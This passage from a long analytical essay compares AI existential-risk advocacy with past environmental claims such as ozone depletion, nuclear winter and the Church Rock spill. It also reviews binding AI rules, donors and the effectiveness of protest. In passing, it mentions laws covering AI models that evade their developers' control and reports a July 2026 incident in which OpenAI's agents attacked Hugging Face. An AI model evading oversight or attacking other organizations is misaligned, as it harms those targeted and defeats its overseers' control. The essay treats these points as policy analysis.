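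Private donors sponsored the claim long before governments did. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has paid for much of the research and policy work on AI risk. Private money can support an unpopular idea for years, but it can also stop suddenly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the staff of its philanthropic fund, which had committed roughly 160 million dollars in less than a year, resigned within days. Moskovitz and another leading donor, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Their donations might be sincere, but neither man can give the claim the legitimacy that UNEP, which had no stake in chemicals, gave the case against CFCs.

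### Which rules bind, and which concern catastrophe

The claim has already helped produce some rules. Whether a court or regulator can enforce a rule is easy to confuse with whether the rule addresses catastrophe.

| Measure | Binding? | Does it address catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Yes, with fines available since August 2026 | Yes, for the most powerful models |
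| California's law on frontier AI | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois laws on AI therapy and hiring | Yes, since August 2025 and January 2026 | No |
| White House accord | No | In part, through internal controls and outside audits |
| US–China dialogue | No | In part, through a channel for AI incidents |

The European rules go furthest. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the act's duties apply to companies either way.

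Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If OpenAI's revenue is 70 billion dollars, as reported, its maximum fine would be 2.1 billion dollars.

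Political pressure can delay rules even after governments have adopted them, as happened with the act. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed its duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring until December 2027 or later, the National Law Review reported that month. Those duties mostly address present harms, so the provisions most closely related to catastrophic risk are now ahead of the rest. Critics of extinction warnings feared this order, though it does not show that the warnings caused the delay.

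California's law requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. That threshold is far below the scale of AI risk as defined here, but the definition includes incidents in which models evade their developers' control, which is one way a catastrophe on that scale could begin. The maximum penalty is a million dollars per violation, which a company with 70 billion dollars in annual revenue takes in about every eight minutes.

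New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Legislators amended it in early 2026, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date as January 1, 2027. WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November. The two Illinois laws are just as binding but address different issues. One restricts the use of AI to provide therapy, and the other bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

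State laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal those laws, since only Congress or the courts can set them aside, but companies have reason to wonder how long the laws will last.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Gizmodo reported in October that he had named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", which may provide some oversight, but a later president could easily disband it.

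A few days before the accord, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Axios, the next exchange was due by November. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement, as reported by The Express Tribune, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Vienna Convention also required no cuts, but it gave governments a forum for negotiating when the evidence changed, and UNEP maintained that forum between meetings. The dialogue has no comparable sponsor, so it could lapse whenever relations between the two countries worsen.

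By the definition used here, the claim has reached the level of action in a limited sense, because Europe and California have binding rules with provisions on catastrophe. The rules mostly regulate procedure, requiring a developer to assess its risks and describe what it will do about them. They don't limit how capable a system may be. They are therefore more like the Paris Agreement, which obliges governments to submit plans, than the Montreal Protocol, which set limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. California's law is stricter than the Paris Agreement in one way, because a developer can be penalized for ignoring its own plan.

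### Can protest restrain a technology that firms want?

Sponsors, unlike most campaigners, work inside institutions. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that outside pressure is unlikely to stop AI, because general-purpose technologies such as printing and electricity nearly always spread.

The researcher Charlie Harrison thinks this is the wrong comparison. If the question is whether people can restrain a technology, he argues, the useful precedents are technologies with similar forces behind them, such as large companies or competing states, and similar reasons for wanting restraint. A printing press in a fifteenth-century workshop had neither. Harrison studied cases that fit better and also involved protest, which he defined broadly enough to include public advocacy. For each he estimated

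*P*(restraint | protest) − *P*(restraint | no protest)

which is the number of percentage points by which protest raised the chance of the outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| More ambitious British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
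| Reagan's shift toward nuclear arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons program, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

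Harvard researchers planned to test equipment over northern Sweden for an experiment that would release reflective particles into the stratosphere. In 2021, the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups objected in an open letter. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee suspended the test. Given the timing, the letter probably influenced the decision, and the university had no large investment to protect.

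Germany is a harder case because its energy companies expected to gain about 73 billion euros from a 2010 law that let reactors run longer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, large protests and the electoral threat from the Green Party helped persuade Chancellor Angela Merkel to reverse the policy. The campaign against genetically modified crops also defeated well-funded companies, but without a disaster on the scale of Fukushima.

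Estimates of protest's effect are among the lowest for the ozone case. Environmental groups publicized Molina and Rowland's theory in the 1970s, and a boycott campaign by Friends of the Earth later helped turn British aerosol makers in favor of regulation. Harrison gives these groups limited credit for the international rules because scientists inside American agencies were pressing for a strong treaty and DuPont's interests had changed. If he is right, the most successful case relied heavily on people who already held official positions.

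The numbers are rough. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case and acknowledges that historians might correct him. He also discloses that he had taken part in AI protests. He was looking for examples of restraint, so the list can't show how often protest fails, but it does refute the claim that corporate or military interest always wins.

One critic of the comparison with CFCs answered that AI is more like railroads, which nobody restrained because companies expected enormous profits and governments saw a national advantage in building them. CFCs were replaceable, and no country thought its power depended on them. On this view, AI campaigners first need a clear scientific consensus on the danger, because without one, protest may lead politicians to restrict useful systems and leave the dangerous ones alone.

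Harrison replied that energy companies and biotechnology firms also had a lot at stake, that some Swedish politicians thought nuclear weapons vital to national security, and that spending on AI lobbying was no greater than in several of his cases. The last point is less convincing now, because Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than 100 million dollars.

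The railroad comparison is fair when applied to halting AI, but it is a weaker argument against safety rules. In 1893 Congress required American railroads to fit air brakes and automatic couplers, even though governments and investors still very much wanted railroads. Engineers had already shown that both devices worked. A similar rule for AI would depend on safeguards shown to prevent loss of control, which developers do not yet have.

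### What climate campaigners would do differently

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a longtime climate advocate, offers AI campaigners five lessons from the climate movement's mistakes. One is to avoid building a campaign around a single threshold. Many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, though the science described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above that level, campaigners had to explain why the effort was not already lost. Disputes about when "artificial general intelligence" will arrive could leave AI campaigners in the same position. The essay concedes that the temperature targets also helped advocates hold governments accountable. Because a law needs a number somewhere, such as the AI Act's 10²⁵, the lesson applies better to campaign slogans than to legislation.

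The advocate also regrets that climate campaigners long treated adaptation as giving up. Al Gore dismissed it in 1992 as "a kind of laziness", and preparations for floods and heat fell behind as a result. The equivalent for AI would be making society more resilient to systems that regulators fail to stop. Resilience is a sound goal for cyberattacks or engineered diseases, which better defenses can contain, but it helps less with a permanent loss of control, which by definition nobody could recover from.

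Other advice concerns the public. Climate campaigners relied for years on facts and fear, and according to the essay, much of their audience responded with denial and helplessness. In an Anthropic survey it cites, 64 per cent of people named job loss as a concern about AI and 27 per cent named rogue AI, the lowest share of any item. Trippenbach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their message test.

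The essay also doubts that a crisis will make campaigning unnecessary. It adopts the writer Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old system, all at once. By that account, AI had a crisis in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. There were also plenty of policy proposals, but no broad movement to keep up the pressure. The voluntary accord that followed in September is consistent with this argument but doesn't confirm it, because a movement might not have won anything stronger.

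The advocate thinks climate campaigners gave up on China too early. China resisted binding targets for years and then became the largest producer of solar panels. The comparison is encouraging for the new dialogue, but it is limited because China could help the climate by selling a profitable product, while restraint on AI would mean giving one up.

An earlier essay, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023), comes closest to Hannigan's sixth condition. It recommends building organizations and relationships with politicians before anyone has settled on a policy. Its main example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which committed hundreds of billions of dollars to clean energy. The essay credits groups that had spent years developing climate policies and earning the trust of legislators.

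In July 2025 Congress ended or cut short many of the act's clean energy tax credits, which shows that organizations that work patiently to win a law can still lose much of it three years later. UNEP's work on ozone lasted longer, partly because DuPont and its customers soon had factories and products that depended on the new rules.

The 2023 essay also advises campaigners to play a long game, because it assumed the most serious risks were still some way off. Climate advocates had decades to learn from failure, but *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that AI may not allow that much time. If so, the advice to build institutions first is harder to follow and more important, since a new agency needs years to recruit staff and earn trust.

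The 2026 essay suggests that AI might be more tractable than climate change in one way. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems. In that respect, AI looks more like CFCs, which had so few producers that Tolba could meet with nearly all of them in one room.

AI risk **partly meets** the condition of an institutional sponsor. The EU AI Office comes closest, with a lasting mandate and real powers, but it supervises the European market and does not promote the claim to other governments as UNEP did for ozone. The bodies that do work internationally have uncertain funding, broad mandates or no American support, and a new minister could change the direction of the British and American institutes.

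## Environmental claims that stalled, and what they lacked

Ozone depletion and climate change both reached the public agenda, so on their own they can't show what happens to claims that lack some of the six conditions. This section covers five claims that stalled, ordered roughly from least to most famous. Several stalled in one decade or country and succeeded in another.

### Sewage without a spectacle

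Hannigan uses the untreated sewage of Canadian cities as his example of a serious hazard that the media ignored. Campaigners wanted cities to stop piping it into rivers and bays. Bacteria near an outfall are easy to measure, but how much harm the sewage does depends on where it is released. In Victoria, British Columbia, several marine scientists argued that strong currents diluted the sewage so well that a treatment plant would bring little benefit.

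Hannigan observes that the media favor environmental stories that resemble a drama, with heroes, villains and victims. Reporters at Love Canal had a chemical company to blame, but in Victoria every household contributed to the sewage and would have to help pay for a treatment plant. In the early 1990s the claim about Victoria's sewage also lacked a national sponsor, and it did not gain recognition.

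The claim about Victoria's sewage revived a decade later. From 2004 a campaigner appeared around the city dressed as a giant piece of excrement called Mr. Floatie. In 2006 a scientific review warned the region against relying on dilution, and the provincial government ordered it to plan for treatment. Federal regulations followed in 2012, requiring cities across Canada to treat their sewage by deadlines that run as late as 2040. Victoria's plant began operating in 2020. The sewage had changed little since Hannigan wrote about it, but the claim now had a symbol and official sponsors. This fits Hannigan's list of conditions, though complaints from neighboring Washington State also put pressure on the province.

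### The Church Rock spill

On July 16, 1979, an earthen dam failed at a uranium mill near Church Rock, New Mexico. About 1,100 tons of uranium waste and 94 million gallons of radioactive water escaped into the Puerco River, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Church Rock Uranium Mill Spill*. The waste traveled at least 80 miles, past the homes of about 1,700 Navajo people, according to the Science History Institute's *On Poisoned Ground*. Residents said the waste had poisoned the river their livestock drank from, and they wanted it cleaned up.

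There was strong evidence that someone should have prevented the spill. The company and government agencies knew that the dam stood on unsound ground. Large cracks had appeared in 1977, and Roll Call's *Decades Later, Contamination Still Pervades Navajo Land* (2014) reports that they were plugged with clay.

By a common estimate, the Church Rock spill released 46 curies, which is more than Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania reactor accident of that March, only if one leaves out the reactor's radioactive gases. Many accounts, including the Environment & Society Portal's, say that the spill released more radiation. The reactor released about 15 curies of radioactive iodine and roughly 2.5 million curies of the gases, which dispersed quickly and which the body barely absorbs. The spill, however, contaminated a riverbed that people and animals went on using.

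Three Mile Island became one of the most famous accidents of the century, while Church Rock received far less coverage. Hannigan cites a test by the political scientist Cynthia Enloe that helps explain the difference. Under this test, an event becomes an environmental issue if it attracts media attention, involves the government, requires a government decision, does not look like a freak occurrence, and affects the interests of many citizens. Three Mile Island easily met these criteria. It was near several cities, officials had to decide whether to evacuate them, and *The China Syndrome*, a Hollywood film about a reactor accident, had opened twelve days earlier. Church Rock was remote, and New Mexico's governor turned down the Navajo Nation's request for a federal disaster declaration.

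Hannigan also considers stature, meaning how highly the public regards the people or place under threat. He notes that middle-class audiences have long given low stature to poor Black and Hispanic communities near polluters in the American South. Navajo ranchers probably had low stature too. None of the six conditions concerns who is in danger, so the list leaves out what may have been the most important reason for the neglect.

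The spill remains on record. American Social History Project's *Devastation After the Church Rock Uranium Mill Spill* reprints a 1983 news article on Navajo residents' worries. Inside Climate News' *In New Mexico, a Walk Commemorates the Nuclear Disaster* reports that a walk still commemorates the spill, though few people outside the Navajo Nation remember it. The broader problem of uranium on Navajo land eventually gained official recognition. Arnold's *Once Upon a Mine* (2014) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency had mapped 521 abandoned mines there.

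Recognition has not brought a solution. The agencies first planned to finish cleaning up the Northeast Church Rock Mine, a separate site near the mill, by 2011, but the main work has still not begun (McCumber 2026, *Uranium waste keeps Navajo families from returning home amid empty cleanup promises*). The mine was the top priority among 523 sites. McCumber reports that crews have moved about 200,000 tons of contaminated soil away from homes, and that most of the mine's 1.4 million tons of waste is supposed to go to the site of the mill whose dam failed. A new uranium operation is planned for Church Rock and nearby Crownpoint. The Navajo Nation's environmental agency opposes it, and New Mexico is challenging its license renewal (Quintero 2026, *Navajo EPA opposes Church Rock uranium project*).

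### Light pollution and the missing demand

Unlike Church Rock, light pollution has a worldwide measurement that anyone can understand. *Light Pollution* (2024), a briefing by the International Union for Conservation of Nature, reports that the number of visible stars fell by 7 to 10 per cent a year from 2011 to 2022.

That figure garbles its source. Christopher Kyba and colleagues, who published the study in *Science* in 2023, used more than 51,000 observations by volunteers to estimate that the night sky had become 7 to 10 per cent *brighter* each year. Stars disappear from view more slowly than the sky brightens. In the researchers' example, a child born where 250 stars are visible would see only about 100 at the age of 18. That is a loss of about 5 per cent a year:

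250 × 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 99

The IUCN briefing gives the same fall from 250 to 100 but puts it within a decade. The correct rate is still fast, and the harm extends beyond astronomy. Artificial light disorients migrating birds and newly hatched sea turtles, disrupts pollination and wastes energy.

*Towards sustainable nocturnal environment management* (Bebronne, Heng and Limbourg, 2024) examines party programs, laws and press coverage of public lighting to explain why light pollution has so little political force in Wallonia, the mainly French-speaking region of Belgium. Authorities and citizens knew little about light pollution, and politicians echoed a long-standing belief that lighting keeps people safe. The study also cites research suggesting that most people are so used to artificial light that they place little value on a dark sky.

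Hannigan's economic condition is partly met here, because better lighting saves money. DarkSky International, which campaigns for limits on light, says that poorly aimed or unshielded lamps waste a third of all light in developed countries. But LEDs have made light so cheap that owners tend to install more of it, and the saving from any one lamp is too small for anyone to organize a lobby around it, so the size of the incentive evidently matters too.

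In Wallonia the claim stalled before it reached the political agenda. France, Slovenia and Croatia have passed laws against light pollution, and French shops have had to turn off their window lights at night since 2013. More than 350 places around the world are certified as dark-sky sites. Despite these successes, the sky is still getting brighter, so the problem is far from solved even where the claim has led to action.

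### Bovine growth hormone: stalled under one frame

In the 1980s the chemical company Monsanto developed a genetically engineered growth hormone that raised a cow's milk yield by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. Opponents, including Jeremy Rifkin, said it would harm cows, might harm people who drank the milk, and would drive small farms out of business by adding to a milk surplus.

The evidence partly supported this. Treated cows had more udder infections, but American regulators concluded that the milk was safe to drink and approved the hormone in 1993. The claim had a popularizer and plenty of press coverage, but no federal agency took it up. In his first edition, Hannigan treated it as a claim that was never fully recognized as an environmental problem. According to Betts's review, Hannigan thought its weak link with social justice had seriously handicapped it.

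That explanation needs qualifying, because opponents did have an argument about justice. Large dairies could use the hormone more easily than small ones, and Wisconsin and Minnesota temporarily banned it partly to protect their farmers. But this argument was about farm incomes and did little to make the hormone an environmental issue. If a claim can have a link to justice and still stall, an analyst can always say afterward that the link was too weak.

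Events after 1995 fit Hannigan's classification less well. Canada refused to approve the hormone in 1999 and the European Union banned it permanently, both mainly because of its effects on cows. It remained legal in the United States, but farmers were giving it to only about 17 per cent of American dairy cows in 2007, and Walmart stopped using milk from treated cows for its own brand the next year. Opponents got much of what they wanted by arguing about animal welfare and consumer choice.

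Trippenbach and colleagues hope AI risk can be addressed by a similarly indirect route, through public anger about chatbots. The hormone was the easier case, because a ban adopted to protect cows also removed the product that worried consumers.

### Nuclear winter: fame without staying power

Nuclear winter, a name coined by Richard Turco, is the claim that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight, cool the earth and ruin harvests, causing starvation even in countries that were not bombed. The claim came from prominent scientists. Paul Crutzen, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, suggested in 1982 with John Birks that smoke could darken the sky for weeks. In December 1983 Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated in *Science* that temperatures over land could fall to between −15°C and −25°C after a large war, even in summer.

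Sagan was probably the best-known scientist in America, thanks to his television series *Cosmos*. He described the findings in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, almost two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. In the journal *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that a war might trigger the catastrophe above a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads. The superpowers had about 50,000 between them, and he called on them to cut their arsenals below the threshold.

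His calculation rested on a one-dimensional model, which treated the atmosphere as a single column of air without winds, seasons or heat from the oceans. The modelers said that oceans would soften the cooling. When Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson used a three-dimensional model, the average summer cooling over northern land came out closer to 12°C than to the original 35°C or so. They wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that the apocalyptic version of the hypothesis now had a "vanishingly low level of probability", and they found no sharp threshold.

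Schneider and Thompson still thought the cooling could devastate agriculture. A drop of 12°C in July would destroy most grain crops, and an international review by about 300 scientists had concluded in 1985 that more people might starve after a nuclear war than die in it. But the revised version became known as "nuclear autumn", which made it sound mild. Sagan had also presented the claim as one about a sharp threshold, so when the threshold disappeared, opponents could say the whole claim had collapsed.

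Governments also found ways to accept the claim without changing course. In 1985 the US Defense Department told Congress that nuclear winter was possible, and that this strengthened the case for deterrence and for President Reagan's planned missile defenses. Sagan used the same finding to call for fewer weapons. The department's response is a clear example of the co-optation that Hannigan warns about.

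Nuclear winter then lost most of its audience when the Cold War ended, because it could happen only after a nuclear war, and by 1991 few people expected one. That year Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt harvests in South Asia. The smoke stayed too low in the atmosphere to do so, and he later acknowledged the mistake. The episode made it easier to dismiss his larger claim, even though oil wells burning in a desert are a poor stand-in for hundreds of burning cities.

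No one was left whose job was to keep studying nuclear winter. The National Academy of Sciences, the International Council of Scientific Unions and a UN expert group had each published a study in the 1980s, but none of these studies continued after its report. Climate change got a continuing body, the IPCC, in 1988, at about the same time. A similar body for nuclear winter could have treated the lower estimates as a routine revision, much as the IPCC has revised its own figures.

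The danger fell even though the claim failed. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the models had influenced him, but both sides had enough political and financial reasons to make cuts without them, and no treaty based its limits on smoke. The sequence of recognition, action and solution does not allow for a harm becoming less likely without binding rules based on the claim.

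### How official studies revived it

A small group of researchers returned to the subject in the 2000s with modern climate models. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues calculated that a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could cool the world by about 1.25°C. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that more than 2 billion people could starve after a larger war between those countries, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

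The dispute has moved to an earlier step in the causal chain. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated a burning city in 2018 and found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere than earlier studies had estimated. Soot can stay in the stratosphere for years, while rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere within weeks. Researchers have since measured smoke from large wildfires in Canada and Australia and found that sunlight heated the soot and lifted it into the stratosphere. That supports one step in the argument, but it can't show how much soot a burning city would produce.

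Official bodies have now taken up the claim again. Congress requested a study from the National Academies, which reported in June 2025 that large uncertainties remain at every step from the choice of targets to the effect on society. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted, over the opposition of France, Russia and the United Kingdom, to create a panel of 21 scientists to examine the effects of nuclear war. The panel is due to report in 2027. Both studies are again temporary, so the claim still has no permanent sponsor.

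### Which case does AI risk resemble?

The table marks each claim for the period in which it stalled, by the same standards as AI risk.

| Condition | Sewage (early 1990s) | Church Rock (1979) | Light pollution (2024) | Growth hormone (US, 1990s) | Nuclear winter (1980s) | AI risk (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific authority | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Popularizers | Partly | Not met | Partly | Met | Met | Met |
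| Media attention | Not met | Not met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Dramatization | Partly | Not met | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly |
| Economic incentives | Not met | Not met | Partly | Partly | Not met | Partly |
| Institutional sponsor | Not met | Partly | Partly | Not met | Partly | Partly |

By a simple count of identical marks, bovine growth hormone is the closest match to AI risk, with five out of six. Nuclear winter and light pollution have four each. This ranking reflects the coarseness of the marks more than the similarity of the claims. Veterinarians had measured the hormone's effects on cows, while nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, yet both are marked "partly met". The ranking also depends on a difference of one mark on one condition.

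Nuclear winter is closer in substance to AI risk. Scientists had to rely on models and partial evidence to warn of a catastrophe that nobody could observe in time to prevent. Famous popularizers spoke with more certainty than many of their colleagues, and the remedy would have restricted something that powerful states considered essential to their security. Some people now promote both claims. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories to pause large AI experiments. The institute also warns, in *Our content* on its website, that about 13,000 warheads are on "hair-trigger alert" and could cause a "decades-long" nuclear winter. Only around 2,000 warheads are on high alert, and in most models the cooling fades after about ten years. Such overstatements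 give critics grounds for attack, as Sagan's threshold did.

AI risk differs from nuclear winter in its financial incentives and its evidence. Few companies stood to profit from preventing nuclear winter, whereas AI developers might earn more from a system that customers can trust. AI researchers can also test a new generation of systems every few months, while nobody could test nuclear winter directly. Evidence for or against the early steps toward an AI catastrophe should therefore accumulate much faster than it did for nuclear winter.

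AI risk also depends less on another fear than nuclear winter did. Nuclear winter gave people who already feared nuclear war one more reason to fear it, and they lost interest in nuclear winter when that fear faded. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a collapse in investment or a long pause in technical progress. Either could make warnings about future systems seem out of date, even if developers later resumed work on them. A permanent sponsor would matter most then, and AI risk is weak on that condition for much the same reason nuclear winter was.

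Nuclear winter had the better image of the two, since everyone knows what winter is and the metaphor describes the mechanism fairly well, but the claim still stalled. This should discourage advocates who think AI risk mainly needs an image like the ozone hole.

### Severity is not enough

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, has made a broader comparison. Its *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* summarizes a 2022 chapter in which Seth Baum and three colleagues drew lessons for AI from biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. Their first lesson is that the extreme severity of a risk "may not be sufficient" to motivate action, which is a weaker claim than saying that severity usually fails to do so.

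Evidence on public opinion supports this. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, used published forecasts and polls to study how people perceive AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. People saw a greater risk of catastrophe or extinction from such AI than from other existential threats. Yet in the polls described earlier, people ranked AI below war and unemployment as a problem. Telling them the outcome would be even worse is unlikely to change that ranking.

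Baum and his colleagues also conclude that incentives and cultural outlook influence how people perceive a global risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain. This could help explain why the Pentagon and Sagan interpreted the same models so differently. Baum and his colleagues add that success often depends on support from those who stand to lose. DuPont's change of position is one example. Another is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where scientists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering that restricted their own experiments. AI developers have also paused some of their own work, but the Asilomar scientists depended on government grants, and in 1976 the main American funder made their precautions a condition of funding. No funder has similar power over the leading AI companies.

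Asteroids are the most encouraging case. GCRI notes that policymakers learned to take the risk seriously despite a high "giggle factor", which AI risk shares because of its association with science fiction. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks the size of the earth. Four years later NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of the near-earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide, and in 2022 it deliberately changed an asteroid's orbit with a spacecraft. The comet demonstrated the danger without harming anyone, NASA was a permanent sponsor, and no industry profits from asteroid impacts. Because planetary defense costs a few hundred million dollars a year at most, politicians could act on the risk at little expense, which they could not do with a limit on the most capable AI systems.

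Beard and Bronson (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, are more optimistic about learning from such history. They recommend repeating key messages about risks, modeling extreme scenarios, managing the pace of research and making its findings public. Sagan and his colleagues modeled an extreme scenario and publicized it widely. Their experience suggests that advocates should also say in advance how far the estimates might move, so that a lower figure doesn't look like a defeat.

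### The claims nobody recorded

All these comparisons include too few failures, because a claim that stalled completely leaves few traces, perhaps a letter to a health department or a paper that nobody cited. Each case here is a failure only by comparison with ozone. Hannigan could write about Canadian sewage because a campaigner had already persuaded a newspaper to print the comparison with oil tankers. Church Rock has an annual walk and several histories, and nuclear winter was one of the most famous scientific claims of its decade.

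Claims that came close to success probably met more of the six conditions than those that disappeared early, so testing the conditions on near misses makes successes and failures look more alike than they are. In the table, nuclear winter and light pollution each met at least five conditions fully or partly. The conditions may distinguish successful claims from failed ones better than these cases suggest, but a researcher can't establish that from only the cases people remember.

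A fairer test would select claims without regard to whether they succeeded. For example, a researcher could take every hazard that scientists reported to a national environmental agency in 1975, record which of the six conditions each had met by 1980, and check which had led to binding rules by 2000. Most of these hazards would probably be unfamiliar to readers, and some would not have merited lasting attention.

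## Does meeting the conditions show that a danger is real?

Hannigan's list concerns whether a claim succeeds, and false claims can succeed too. Some skeptics go further and treat the signs of success as evidence against a claim. They reason that someone must have manufactured AI risk because it has famous popularizers, frightening films and wealthy sponsors.

Philosophers have paid little attention to the inference that a danger is not real because it has been publicized. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three common objections, including the complaint that the subject distracts people from current problems, but this inference is not among them.

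It is easier to find in the climate debate. Demeritt (2006), in *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique*, quotes a 2003 speech in which Senator James Inhofe said he believed man-made global warming was "the greatest hoax ever perpetrated on the American people". Inhofe blamed "liberal Hollywood elitists" and people who were "in it for the money", who roughly match Hannigan's popularizers and economic incentives. He also claimed to have sound science on his side, so his argument did not depend only on the campaigners' motives.

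Ozone depletion also had a chemist who toured the country, a joke in a television comedy, a colorful map, a United Nations agency and a company that expected to profit from substitutes, and CFCs really were destroying ozone. Heavy promotion therefore does not prove that a danger is false. But one case is little evidence of how often promoted dangers are real, so a skeptic can still maintain that most of the heavily promoted ones turn out to be false. Advocates of action on AI, in turn, cannot conclude that the danger is real because their campaign resembles the one against CFCs, since a campaign about a nonexistent danger could resemble it too.

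### Hannigan's agnosticism and its critics

Hannigan did not draw the skeptics' conclusion. According to Betts's review, he thought sociologists should leave the causes and size of environmental problems to natural scientists, because sociologists are not qualified to assess global warming or acid rain. His agnosticism therefore leaves open whether a fear is justified, whereas the skeptics treat a sociological explanation of the fear as an answer to that question.

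Betts accepts this approach for explaining why an idea spread, where a sociologist should not simply answer that the idea was true. But she argues that sociologists can be agnostic on that question without being agnostic in the rest of their work, and that in practice agnosticism can turn into "studied indifference" to the hazard itself. She also denies that it guarantees objectivity, because a decision not to study a hazard has political consequences too. Hannigan's own book gives her some support, since he called the evidence for biodiversity loss weak, which is the kind of judgment he had said sociologists could not make.

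Woodgate and Redclift (1998) have a different objection in *From a 'Sociology of Nature' to Environmental Sociology*. People understand nature through their culture, but nature also feeds and injures them, which "disembodied social constructions" cannot do. They want sociologists to treat nature as both a physical environment and a set of symbols. They also cite Riley Dunlap and William Catton's charge that extreme relativism is conservative in effect, because someone who considers every claim equally valid has no reason to act on any of them. The charge is fair against relativists, but it doesn't apply to Hannigan, who declined to judge the claims but did not call them equally valid.

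Part of the trouble is that critics confuse several meanings of "construction", as Demeritt points out. The word can mean that people built the institutions of science, that they agreed on its standards of proof, or even that believing in gravity makes it real. Hannigan's list requires only that people turned ozone loss into a public issue, which nobody disputes. The confusion still worried Bruno Latour, one of the founders of science studies. Demeritt reports that after climate skeptics began using similar arguments, Latour asked whether he had been wrong to help invent the field.

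### Which conditions could track the truth

Only one of the six conditions, independent scientific validation, bears directly on whether a claim is true. It requires researchers who did not make the claim to test it in a way that could contradict it. The other five mainly reflect how much attention a claim gets and who has a stake in it. A gifted speaker, a sympathetic editor, a memorable image, a firm with something to sell and an agency with a budget can all help a false claim as well as a true one.

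Demeritt finds two possible roles for the public in the work of the sociologist Ulrich Beck, and they help explain what those five conditions are good for. In the first, citizens double-check scientific findings. In the second, they leave the findings to scientists and ask, "How do we wish to live?" Publicity is much better suited to the second role, because it can help a society decide how much a danger matters but does not test the scientific findings.

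The division is not clean. Hannigan's first condition combines validation with authority, and eminent scientists can be wrong. The other five can also carry some information, because reporters consult scientists and NASA could not have mapped an ozone hole that was not there. But if the science is the only route by which the truth affects publicity, someone who already knows the science learns nothing more from the publicity. If *T* means that the claim is true, *V* stands for the results of validation and *A* for public attention, then

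*P*(*T* | *V*, *A*) = *P*(*T* | *V*)

Most people cannot assess the science themselves, so they still have a reason to ask what attention alone is worth.

### What passing the conditions is worth

If *C* means that a claim passes the conditions, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a passing claim is true:

*P*(*T* | *C*) = *P*(*C* | *T*) *P*(*T*) / [*P*(*C* | *T*) *P*(*T*) + *P*(*C* | not *T*) *P*(not *T*)]

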